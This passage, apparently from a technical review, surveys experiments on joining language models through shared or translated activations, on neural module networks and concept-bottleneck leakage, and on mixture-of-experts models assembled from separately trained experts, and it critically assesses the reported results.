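4. Freeze everything. To add a new model, train only its own two adapters. Its vectors must survive the round trip, and its common-space vectors must match the average of the source models' vectors for the same text.

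Adding a model to the common space requires no labels. With 10,000 text positions for training, matching an OLMo-2-7B vector in that space against 3,600 candidates found another model's vector for the same text about 99.6% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then trained probes on the four source models to detect nine properties of a text, such as toxicity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.966 on the source models and, without adjustment, 0.959 on OLMo. Separate probes trained inside each source model scored 0.963. A tool built to describe Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words also worked on the other models through the interface. A classifier reading those descriptions identified the kind of text 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% to 94% of the time for the other models, but the classifier recognised only 6% of OLMo's sentiment examples.

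The interface is less universal than the paper's subtitle suggests, because Kim and colleagues screened the models first. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama, tested how often the map could find the matching vector among 4,096, and kept the models that succeeded more than half the time. Four candidates scored 98.6% to 99.6%. They excluded the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which scored 0.1% to 4.7%. Ten more models later joined the interface successfully, but all came from the same families as the source models.

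### Continuing the computation in another model

A probe works if a few relevant directions survive the conversion. A receiver that continues the computation needs far more of the signal.

Chen and colleagues ran text through the first part of one model, converted the resulting activations, and passed them through the later part of another model. They then measured the loss in predicting the next token. A rise of 0.69 in this loss halves the probability that the model typically gives the correct token.

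| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

They describe the joined models as performing close to the originals. That seems generous, because five of the six joined models did clearly worse than both of the originals they were made from. The sixth, GPT-2 small into medium, was about as good as the weaker original.

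Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined models at the output head, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. They fitted an affine map from one model's final hidden state to the input of another model's head. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers this layer, though models with different training don't meet its conditions exactly. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% through the head of Gemma3-270M, a tiny model that scored 22% alone. Gemma3-270M scored 21% through Qwen2.5-7B's head. The joined model therefore performed about as well as the model that supplied the hidden state, which does nearly all the computation.

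Some joins also produced coherent answers of up to 128 tokens. Human raters gave the better joins an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good intact models. Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated strongly (0.898) with how often the two tokenizers produced the same tokens. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in good pairs and at most 24% in failed pairs. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did poorly even when the tokenizers matched.

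When Gorbett and Jana took the vectors from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up the model, accuracy was 0%. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the main text does not say whether the receiver's remaining layers processed the converted vectors. If the vectors went straight to the output head, they would probably have failed even if they had come from the receiver itself.

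Kim and colleagues inserted one model's converted vector halfway up another model, at the last token of a text, and ran the receiver's upper layers to predict the next token. The prediction matched the intact receiver's 72% to 88% of the time, whereas the two original models agreed with each other only 59% to 67% of the time. The loss rose by at most 0.07 when the receiver was one of the four source models, and by 0.27 to 0.38 when OLMo was the receiver.

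However, the receiver had also processed the same text, and its own vectors for all the earlier tokens stayed in place. Replacing the inserted vector with zeros in a related test raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so the vector did matter. But Kim and colleagues report no control that inserts a vector from a different text, so it is hard to tell how much of the prediction depended on the sender's information.

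In a more demanding test, the second model receives only converted vectors. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NinaXander* with a version of Pythia, which is a transformer, and a version of RWKV, a recurrent model that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. The conditions were favourable because both models have 32 blocks, vectors of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and their base versions were trained on the same text collection. One adapter, used for every layer, learned to reconstruct each model's vectors from a common space and to place the two models' vectors for the same token close together in that space.

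The table shows accuracy on two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 25%:

| System | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| First 5 blocks of Pythia, then RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| First 5 blocks of RWKV, then Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| First 25 blocks of RWKV, then Pythia | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| First 5 blocks of Pythia, then straight to its output head | 26.8% | 30.5% |

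The last row is a control. Five blocks of Pythia can barely answer anything by themselves, so RWKV's later blocks must have done most of the processing needed to answer, using converted vectors. This is the clearest evidence here that one language model's middle layers can use another's signal. Still, no join matched Pythia alone, and only one significantly beat RWKV alone, on one of the two question sets.

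The join from Pythia to RWKV did much worse on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered this to 21.7. The original join probably did worse partly because its adapter had trained only on instructions and responses.

### A close fit that the receiver could not use

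The Pythia experiment by Zhang and Xin, described earlier, combined a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with near-total failure. Both models read the same prompt, which contained a question and the facts needed to answer it. The researchers then replaced the receiver's vectors for the whole prompt, about two thirds of the way up. An answer counted as correct if it appeared as a complete word or phrase in the next 64 tokens. They compared these conditions on 396 questions (383 for the wrong-question control):

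| What the receiver got | Correct answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.84% | Baseline |
| Its own vectors, reinserted | 8.84% | Does the insertion procedure cause damage? |
| Text from the sender instead of the facts | 8.33% | Does ordinary communication help? |
| Its own vectors plus a small translated signal | 9.26% | Does a gentle addition help? |
| A blend of its own and translated vectors | 4.88% | Is partial replacement less harmful? |
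| Translated vectors | 0.25% | Main test |
| Translated vectors, length corrected | 0.76% | Is scale the only problem? |
| Translated vectors from the wrong question | 0.52% | Does the content matter? |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.00% | Is the right length enough? |
| Zeros | 0.25% | How bad is having no signal? |

Errors in the vectors' direction, rather than their length, caused most of the damage. Adding a small signal gave a slight gain, which could be due to chance.

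Scores of 0.76% and 0.52% correspond to about three and two questions per run, which is too few to be good evidence that content specific to each question reached the receiver. Zhang and Xin take the failure with the wrong question's vectors as a sign that the remaining correct answers depended on such content. Text from the sender did not help either, which suggests that no message could have helped much on this task.

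A cosine similarity of 0.97 may also be less impressive than it sounds, because vectors that share a large constant component look similar even if the parts that carry information differ. In the common space that Kotama and colleagues trained, a component that was the same for every token made up 65% of the vectors' squared length. Removing it lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.965 to 0.901.

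Piepereit gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and one converted vector, so the vector was its only source for the question. A small trained nonlinear network did the conversion. For three pairs of models, its output identified the right vector among 20 between 45% and 50% of the time. Piepereit then let the receiver generate 25 tokens and tested whether the text was closer to the original question than to the questions behind the other 19 vectors.

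This worked for one of the three pairs. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the generated text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%, 95% interval 10% to 40%), compared with none when the inserted vector came from a wrong question. Both pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver scored 0%, although the conversion had fitted just as well. Even in the successful trials, Phi-3-mini mostly wrote related material instead of answering the question. Given the vector for "What is the square of 9?", for example, it wrote about the area of a triangle.

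### The same base model with different private signals

Marincat tested whether groups of modules that learn to communicate end up with the same signals. Each group had four cells, all running the same frozen language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a small set of extra trained weights. The cells performed a chain of arithmetic operations on the numbers 0 to 16. Each received only part of the problem and passed two vectors to the next. Within each of the six groups studied, swapping signals for the same number between problems left 94% to 100% of answers correct.

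Marincat then moved signals between groups, in all 30 possible directions. Two groups that had started from the same initial weights but trained on the data in a different order had perfectly interchangeable signals. A second pair with shared initial weights was partly compatible, with accuracy falling to 75% in the worst case. Every exchange failed in the other 26 directions, where the groups had different initial weights, even though all the groups used the same base model.

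Fitted conversions did not solve the problem. Marincat fitted maps using nine of the 17 numbers and tested them on the other eight. Rotations averaged 36% correct, linear maps 20% and small nonlinear maps 10%, so more flexible maps did worse. In this experiment, knowing how two groups represent some values was not enough to translate the rest. A good conversion may still exist, because nine numbers provide little information for fitting a map between such large vectors.

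### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Chen and colleagues' join from the smaller to the larger Pythia model raised the loss by 0.85, so the correct token typically became less than half as likely. Damage of that size could easily ruin performance on a question-answering task where the receiver already scored below 9%. Chen's positive result and Zhang and Xin's negative one may therefore reflect similar damage. Kotama and colleagues' best join from Pythia to RWKV raised the loss by only about 0.12 on instruction data, and its accuracy on the science questions held up.

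The training objective also matters. Zhang and Xin fitted the receiver's vectors without checking how the receiver used them, and they recommend training for that use directly. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) does this with a transformer's cache, the stored vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. It trains a conversion of the cache both to match the receiver's cache and to support the receiver's text generation. In tests on pairs of Qwen3 models where the receiver had not seen the input, this method beat both text messages and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 cases.

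But Kotama and colleagues never trained on the receiver's output, and their join worked. They restored the mean and scale of each number in the vector, whereas Zhang and Xin corrected only the vector's overall length. Kotama and colleagues point out this difference but did not test its effect.

What a successful join shows depends on the layer. Joining at the last layer is easier because any error passes through only the output head, but it leaves the receiver almost nothing to compute. If the join is in the middle, dozens of later layers may amplify the error. Kim and colleagues made a middle-layer join easier by replacing only one token's vector in the receiver.

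The choice of models also matters. Mistral-7B, the receiver in both of Piepereit's failures, was one of the five models that failed Kim and colleagues' screen. But a model that fails one test can still be compatible with other models. Apertus-8B had the lowest score in that screen, yet Gorbett and Jana got some of their better text by passing Mistral-Nemo's final vectors through an Apertus output head. Compatibility seems to depend on the particular pair and layer.

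Most of these experiments kept the receiver frozen. Marincat cites a 2026 study by Li and others in which adapting the receiver made memories transferred from another model useful again. That approach suits engineers who need a working system rather than researchers testing whether two models already fit.

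## Modules with named functions

In some networks, unlike the language models in those experiments, the designer assigns each part a job in advance and names the part after it, for example "find" or "count". The name roughly specifies the part's interface, because it indicates what the output should mean. But the trained part may not do that job.

### A network assembled for each question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced networks that answer questions about images by wiring modules together differently for each question. The modules mostly exchange attention maps, which are grids of numbers that should be high wherever the image contains the thing in question. There are five types of module:

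- **Attend** turns the image into a map, so attend(dog) should mark the dogs.
- **Re-attend** turns one map into another, for example by shifting it upwards.
- **Combine** merges two maps into one.
- **Classify** takes the image and a map and outputs an answer, such as a colour.
- **Measure** takes only a map and outputs an answer, such as "yes" or a number.

The word in parentheses selects a set of weights, so attend(dog) and attend(red) have the same design but different weights. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), calls the module that locates things "find".

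To choose the layout, a standard grammar parser analyses the question, and fixed rules convert the result into a tree of modules. Words at the ends of the tree become attend modules. Words in the middle become re-attend modules if they have one input and combine modules if they have two. The top of the tree becomes a measure module for yes-or-no questions and a classify module for all others. The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" goes through these steps:

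1. Attend(red) and attend(circle) each read the image. One outputs a map of the red shapes and the other a map of the circles.
2. Re-attend(above) shifts the circle map so that it marks the areas above the circles.
3. Combine(and) keeps the places that both the red map and the shifted map mark.
4. Measure(is) reads the remaining map and outputs "yes" if it marks anything.

Only the two attend modules receive the image, so everything the later modules need has to be in the maps.

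Andreas and colleagues stress that the names are only a convenience. Attend(cat) has to learn to detect cats during training, when all the modules learn together from questions and correct answers. The modules are therefore not trained independently, and they could answer correctly in a familiar layout while dividing the work differently than their names suggest. A better test is to reuse them in layouts that did not appear in training.

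For this test, Andreas and colleagues wrote 244 yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. When they trained the system without any questions that need six modules, its accuracy on those questions was 89.7%, compared with 85.2% when training included them. Always giving the more common answer would score 61.7%. On questions about real photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%. The full system scored 54.8%, but part of that performance came from a recurrent network, separate from the named modules, that read the whole question and predicted an answer directly.

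### New pairs of familiar objects

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether module networks can handle new combinations of familiar objects. Each image contained five letters or digits, and each question asked whether one character was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. There are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, training questions paired each first character with only one second character, so the million training examples used just 144 different questions, and the test used the rest.

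All the module networks had three modules of the same design, one for each object and one for the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues compared two ways of connecting them. In the tree layout, the two object modules process the image separately, and the relation module receives both their outputs. In the chain layout, the image goes through the first object's module, then the second object's, then the relation's.

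The tree generalised almost perfectly to the new pairs, while the chain did barely better than guessing. Two general-purpose networks for answering questions about images, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%. The chain made few errors when training included every question, so a test on familiar combinations would not have revealed its weakness. On new pairs, the answers of five chain networks trained the same way hardly agreed.

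Bahdanau and colleagues then had the network learn which of the two layouts to use. Networks that started with a 10% probability of using the tree ended with an error rate of 32% or 48% in the hardest version, depending on the type of module, while those that started at 90% ended below 0.5%. They also fixed the tree and had the network learn which words of the question each module should use. The average error rate was 27% with one partner per character, but with two partners, nine out of ten runs were nearly perfect.

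Much of the generalisation therefore came from the designers' choice of layout. A 2021 follow-up, *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, gives the same caution about comparing module networks with general-purpose ones, since only the module networks received the best layout in advance.

### Whether "find" finds

Correct answers in new layouts are only indirect evidence of what each module does. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' outputs directly. They call a module faithful if it does the job its name describes.

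The networks predict whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. An object detector first draws boxes around the objects, and the modules pass one probability per box to one another. To check "All the dogs are black", the networks compare two counts, count(find(dogs)) and count(filter(black, find(dogs))).

Suppose four boxes contain two black dogs, a brown dog and a cat. The middle column of the table below shows what the modules should do. In the last column, `find` does part of `filter`'s job by returning only the black dogs.

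| Step | Faithful modules | Find returns only black dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Find(dogs) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Filter(black) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| "There are two black dogs" | 2 = 2, true | 2 = 2, true |
| "All the dogs are black" | 3 ≠ 2, false | 2 = 2, true |

Find can make this mistake because the underlying language model computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. The vector Find receives for "dogs" may therefore also encode that the dogs are black. This is leakage, since the interface should pass only the one word.

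To measure faithfulness, Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark the correct boxes for every module in 536 examples, then computed an F1 score for the boxes each module chose. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector's boxes did not always match the experts'.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Count module that also sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
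| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small count module that ignores overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was the least faithful. Its count module received image features as well as probabilities, so it could learn to do the work of find and filter itself. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet count produced the correct number. For the last row, Subramanian and colleagues also blanked out the other words in the sentence before computing a word's vector, and first trained find and filter on labelled boxes from another dataset. Faithfulness rose to 0.47, still far below the maximum, and accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than that of the least faithful network.

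They found a similar problem with questions about text. One module could extract an answer directly from the passage, skipping the other steps. Removing that module made the others more faithful but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

More faithful modules did not always generalise better. On new kinds of image questions, the least faithful network tended to do best. In one test on text, networks were trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, with the correct layout supplied. Extra training on the modules' intermediate outputs raised the score on that test from 32.3 to 78.3.

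### What a concept score can carry

Concept bottleneck models have named signals rather than named modules. A hard model passes each concept to its classifier as yes or no, while a soft model passes it as a probability.

Suppose "black wings" is the only concept, and the birds are crows and ravens in equal numbers. The correct value is "yes" for every bird, but if every crow scores 0.97 and every raven scores 0.91, the score is enough to identify each bird's species. Training on the concept penalises neither score much, because both are close to 1. If the concept scorer and the classifier train together, training them to predict the species can produce this difference.

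*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated this with artificial datasets in which the concepts revealed nothing about the label. Models using soft concepts still reached high accuracy, while the accuracy of those using hard concepts fell to about 50%, which is chance. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a similar model that judges whether a digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5". The dataset contains no 4s or 5s, so the correct concept values are always "no", but soft scores still help predict the answer.

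A common measure of this leakage, the concepts-task leakage score, compares the information in the predicted concept with the information in its correct value:

leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the predicted score, C is the correct value, Y is the label and I is mutual information. In the bird example, C reveals nothing about the species, while Ĉ determines it completely. Choosing between two equally likely species takes one bit of information, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Rounding both scores to "yes" reduces it to zero. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains, a negative difference is a sign that the model has learned the concept badly.

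Leakage also makes it harder to correct the model by hand. Suppose an expert confirms that a raven's wings are black and raises the model's score for "black wings" from 0.91 to 1. The classifier has learned to associate higher scores with crows, so it may now give the wrong answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that correcting concepts in a model with leakage can reduce its accuracy.

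Hard concepts remove the differences between probabilities, but they can still leak information. A model could mark "red beak" as present on some birds without one, and the pattern of errors could identify the species. *Promises and Pitfalls* concludes that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the leakage score for four types of concept model, averaged over concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two models with richer concept representations scored about twice as high, at 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based model scored lowest, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The study trained each type of model only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

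The score also measures only information about the label. If the "black wings" signal encoded the photograph's location as well, and location were unrelated to species, the score would be zero. Almudévar and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the signal contain no information about the image beyond the concept. Under that condition, the location would count as leakage, like the unspecified facts in Bagheri's signals.

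Training modules independently removes one cause of leakage. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, built a traffic-sign classifier from separate networks for concepts such as "red border" and "number 5". Each network is trained on its own concept and not on the type of sign, and developers can update one without retraining the rest. A classifier trained on the networks' scores could still rely on accidental differences between them.

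In the example from Heidemann and colleagues, the list of concepts itself also made some signs easy to confuse. A "yield" sign is a white triangle with a red border, and most warning signs have the same features plus a symbol. If the network for that symbol misses it, the system mistakes the warning for a yield sign. Heidemann and colleagues replaced the concept "triangular" with separate concepts for triangles pointing up and down. The yield sign then differed from most warning signs in three concepts instead of one, so a single error was less likely to make the system confuse them.

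### Skills that need familiar partners

Parts of a network can specialise without names or assigned functions, as experts in mixture-of-experts models usually do. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on several calculations at once, with a penalty that favoured fewer connections. They then identified the weights that mattered most for each calculation and recombined them, without retraining, to perform a more complex calculation. The original network had already learned that calculation, and all the parts had been trained together.

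*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested modules that were trained separately. Each module, or skill, is a block of 20 learned vectors placed before a frozen language model's input, like a short piece of text. The six main skills transform strings of digits. For example, "shift left" turns 26647378 into 66473782, and "swap pairs" then turns that into 66747328.

The researchers combined skills in two ways. The first used one call, in which they put both blocks before the digits and asked for the final result. The second used two calls. The model wrote out the result of the first skill, and the researchers then gave it those digits with the second block. Across seven models, including three that edited short records instead of digits, average accuracy was at most 7.6% with one call and at least 88.2% with two. Two calls require more computation, but they give the skills a clear interface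 because the digits have the same meaning in both.

Part of the problem was position, since leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits disabled 63 of 66 skills. Retraining the skills with random vectors or neutral text in between made them much more robust to such material. In the smallest digit model, every retrained skill then scored 100% alone, but the median accuracy for pairs of skills used in one call was still only 0.3%.

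Next, the researchers tested whether training with partners would help, using two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters:

1. They retrained each skill next to frozen blocks for some of the other operations.
2. They tested it with those same blocks.
3. They replaced the partner blocks with new ones, trained separately for the same operations.
4. They also tested it with operations that it had not met as partners.

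Every retrained skill and replacement block scored at least 90% alone. The table gives the median accuracy of the pairs in one call:

| Partner | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Block for an operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new blocks were about as close to the old ones as independent training allows. They had the same starting vectors and training procedure, and differed only in which examples the researchers sampled. In Marincat's experiment, groups with the same starting weights remained at least partly compatible, so a shared starting point does not guarantee a particular degree of compatibility.

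The skills had adapted mainly to particular blocks rather than to the operations those blocks perform, so the name "shift left" and a high score did not guarantee that one block could safely replace another. One exception was a learned "reverse" block, which worked with a built-in operation that was absent from its training. The evidence is limited to simple digit tasks, two related models and two sets of replacement blocks, and the researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results.

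Repaired skills also worked poorly with partners that were not used in the repair. In the smaller model, the researchers retrained the second skill in each pair on correct combined answers while rehearsing its original task. Accuracy rose to 90.4% with the partners used for the repair but was 10.4% with others. Without rehearsal, the repaired skill often lost its ability to work alone.

### When known parts recombine

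*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when familiar modules can fit together in new ways. The modules are steps in a language model's written reasoning. Some perform an operation, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select which earlier result to use next.

The theorem assumes that the model's reasoning follows a hierarchy of such choices. Its condition applies wherever choices meet in a new problem. Let v be the neighbouring choices at that junction, and let W(v) be the set of choices that occurred together with v somewhere in training. The new problem's choice u must satisfy

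u ∈ W(v).

The whole problem may be new, but each junction in it must have appeared in some training problem. If every junction has, the parts can fit together without contradiction. For example, if a new problem requires substituting an earlier result into a second equation, training must have included that combination, not just substitution and the reuse of earlier results separately.

Kong and colleagues tested this idea with functions that transform strings of text. They took a model trained on worked solutions that combined three functions and trained it further by rewarding correct final answers. On new problems that combined four functions, the model scored 4.8% before the further training, 14.8% after further training on single functions, and 42.6% after further training on combinations of three. In another experiment, they left a third of the functions out of the further training.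 Adding those functions back on their own did not help much with longer problems, but adding combinations that contained them did. The results support the idea that models need practice at combining functions, although the best score in the first experiment was below 50%.

The condition is easier to meet if the modules pass less information to each other. In Bahdanau's hardest test, training included only 36 of the 1,260 ordered pairs of characters. If the object modules pass on only the characters' positions, the relation module has probably received similar inputs many times in training, but if they also pass on the characters' identities, the other 1,224 pairs are new to it.

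The theorem doesn't cover blocks of prompt vectors, but the skill experiment fits the same pattern. A new block for a familiar operation creates a new junction if it affects the model differently than the old block did. A module from another developer could also create one, even if it has the right name and performs well alone.

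## Mixture-of-experts models built from separately trained parts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer of a transformer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have many more weights without much more computation per token. Experts look like natural modules. If developers could train each one separately, they could add, replace or remove one without retraining the rest.

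### How the router works

Let x be the vector that reaches the layer for one token. The router has one vector rᵢ for each expert and computes a score zᵢ = rᵢ·x. It keeps the k highest scores, and the layer outputs

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where Eᵢ is expert i and both sums run over the k chosen experts. Suppose that x is (2, 1), there are four experts, and k is 2:

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Weight |
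|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 |

The output is 0.27E₁(x) + 0.73E₃(x), and experts 2 and 4 do no computation for this token. The next token may go to different experts, and each layer selects experts separately. If a developer replaces expert 3 but leaves its router vector alone, the new expert will get the tokens that suited the old one.

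Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss to penalise uneven use.

### Why jointly trained experts are not independent

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router and all the experts train together. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) showed that this ties each expert to its router vector. When a token x goes to an expert, the training updates to that expert's router vector and input weights are all multiples of x, so both accumulate information about the same tokens. In three language models, higher router scores correlated with stronger responses inside the chosen expert. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) swapped routers between two versions of a model and found that performance was best only when the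 router and experts had trained together.

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects at all. Some found that experts prefer certain subjects, while others found that routing mostly follows the particular word or its grammatical role. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the individual neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron's importance for a set of texts as

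I = ‖w‖ · √Σ(pa)²,

where a is the neuron's activation for a token, p is the routing weight of its expert, w is the vector through which the neuron affects the layer's output, and the sum runs over all tokens.

In six models, researchers selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24% and random selections would share about 6%. The models therefore specialise by subject, but the specialised neurons are spread across experts that also serve other subjects. For each subject, 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected only for that subject. Together, these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons.

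An expert's importance can also stay stable while the importance of its individual neurons changes. During OLMoE's pretraining, the median correlation between importance rankings at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) was 0.99 for whole experts and 0.94 for neurons. The small changes in the neuron rankings added up, so the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34.

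Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested independence by switching experts off. They studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters, and named six families of 16 experts in advance, each associated with a language or skill. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Switching it off had to harm its own subject more than switching off random sets of 16 experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed any other subject. Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Switching it off raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The Spanish family passed with one collection of texts but failed with another, because switching it off harmed Arabic too much. The study covers only one model, so it doesn't show how common such modules are.

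### EMO: experts that work in groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the training so that groups of experts could work without the rest. Their model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. During pretraining, the model handles each document as follows:

1. Average the router's probabilities for each expert over all the tokens in the document.
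2. Keep the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Choose every token's experts from that pool.

Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so experts useful for that subject train together without anyone labeling the documents. When Wang and colleagues fixed d, the number of experts in each document's pool, the model worked well only with groups of that size, so they drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 experts that the router can choose from (one more expert processes every token). They also calculated the load-balancing term over many documents at once, because calculating it over just a few pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts, which conflicts with keeping them within a pool.

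The result was tested on exam questions in one subject at a time. For each subject, the experts with the highest average routing probability on a few examples were kept, and the others were deleted.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The standard model still did poorly when its experts were chosen by a more sophisticated method, so the difference between it and EMO comes from training. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the fifth, so modularity slightly lowers overall performance.

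EMO's experts were all trained together, so these results show that a group of them can work without the others, but not that a group trained separately would fit in. In a preliminary test closer to that case, Wang and colleagues took out 32 experts, fine-tuned them as a separate model, and put them back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts on their own, so some of the gain was lost when they were put back.

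### Branch-Train-MiX: train apart, then finish together

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) separately trained three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They combined the copies with the original model, using the feed-forward layers of all four as experts and averaging the attention layers and all other weights. They then added a new router and trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens from all the domains.

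The resulting model averaged 47.9 across a range of tests, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 43.4 for a method that runs the most relevant whole models and averages their predictions. In a shorter experiment, freezing the experts during the final training made almost no difference, so the experts were usable unchanged once the router and the averaged layers had adapted to them. Cutting the experts into pieces and mixing the pieces to form new experts gave much worse results (22.2 against 34.7), so the neurons within each expert seem to work best when kept together.

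After assembly, the experts' names poorly predicted how the router used them. The router hardly used the code expert without load balancing, but with load balancing it used that expert more than any other for both code and mathematics.

Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025) point out in *MixtureKit* that this method takes the separately trained models apart. *BTS* (2025) instead keeps them whole and frozen and trains stitching layers between a central model and the experts, so all the complete models have to fit in memory.

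### FlexOlmo: a frozen common partner

The final training in Branch-Train-MiX needs data from every domain in one place, which is impossible if the data belong to hospitals or companies that can't share them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that step. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then does the following:

1. Build a model with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward layers.
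2. Freeze one copy, along with the attention layers and everything else taken from the public model.
3. Train the other copy and its router vector on the owner's private data.

Each expert learns to work with the same frozen module, called the anchor. Placing all the trained experts alongside the anchor and stacking their router vectors produces the final model.

This procedure never compares two owners' experts with each other during training. Each router vector has learned only when its expert should take over from the public one. Shi and colleagues therefore added a negative number bᵢ to each private expert's score, so that it outranks the public expert only if

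rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x.

They tested the method with one public expert and three trained on mathematics, educational text and code. These are average scores over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Average of all the models' weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with final training on public data only | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo, experts trained without the anchor | 38.8 |
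| FlexOlmo, no training after assembly | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned afterwards on public data | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The gap between 38.8 and 46.7 is the best evidence here that the anchor matters. Starting from the same public model was not enough to make the experts fit together. Most of the loss was in mathematics, where the score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

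Owners can also withdraw their data by removing their expert. When Shi and colleagues removed a news expert from a larger version, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. An expert in use can still reveal some of its training data. When given the openings of documents from the mathematics collection, the assembled model closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them.

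### BAR: separate experts for a finished assistant

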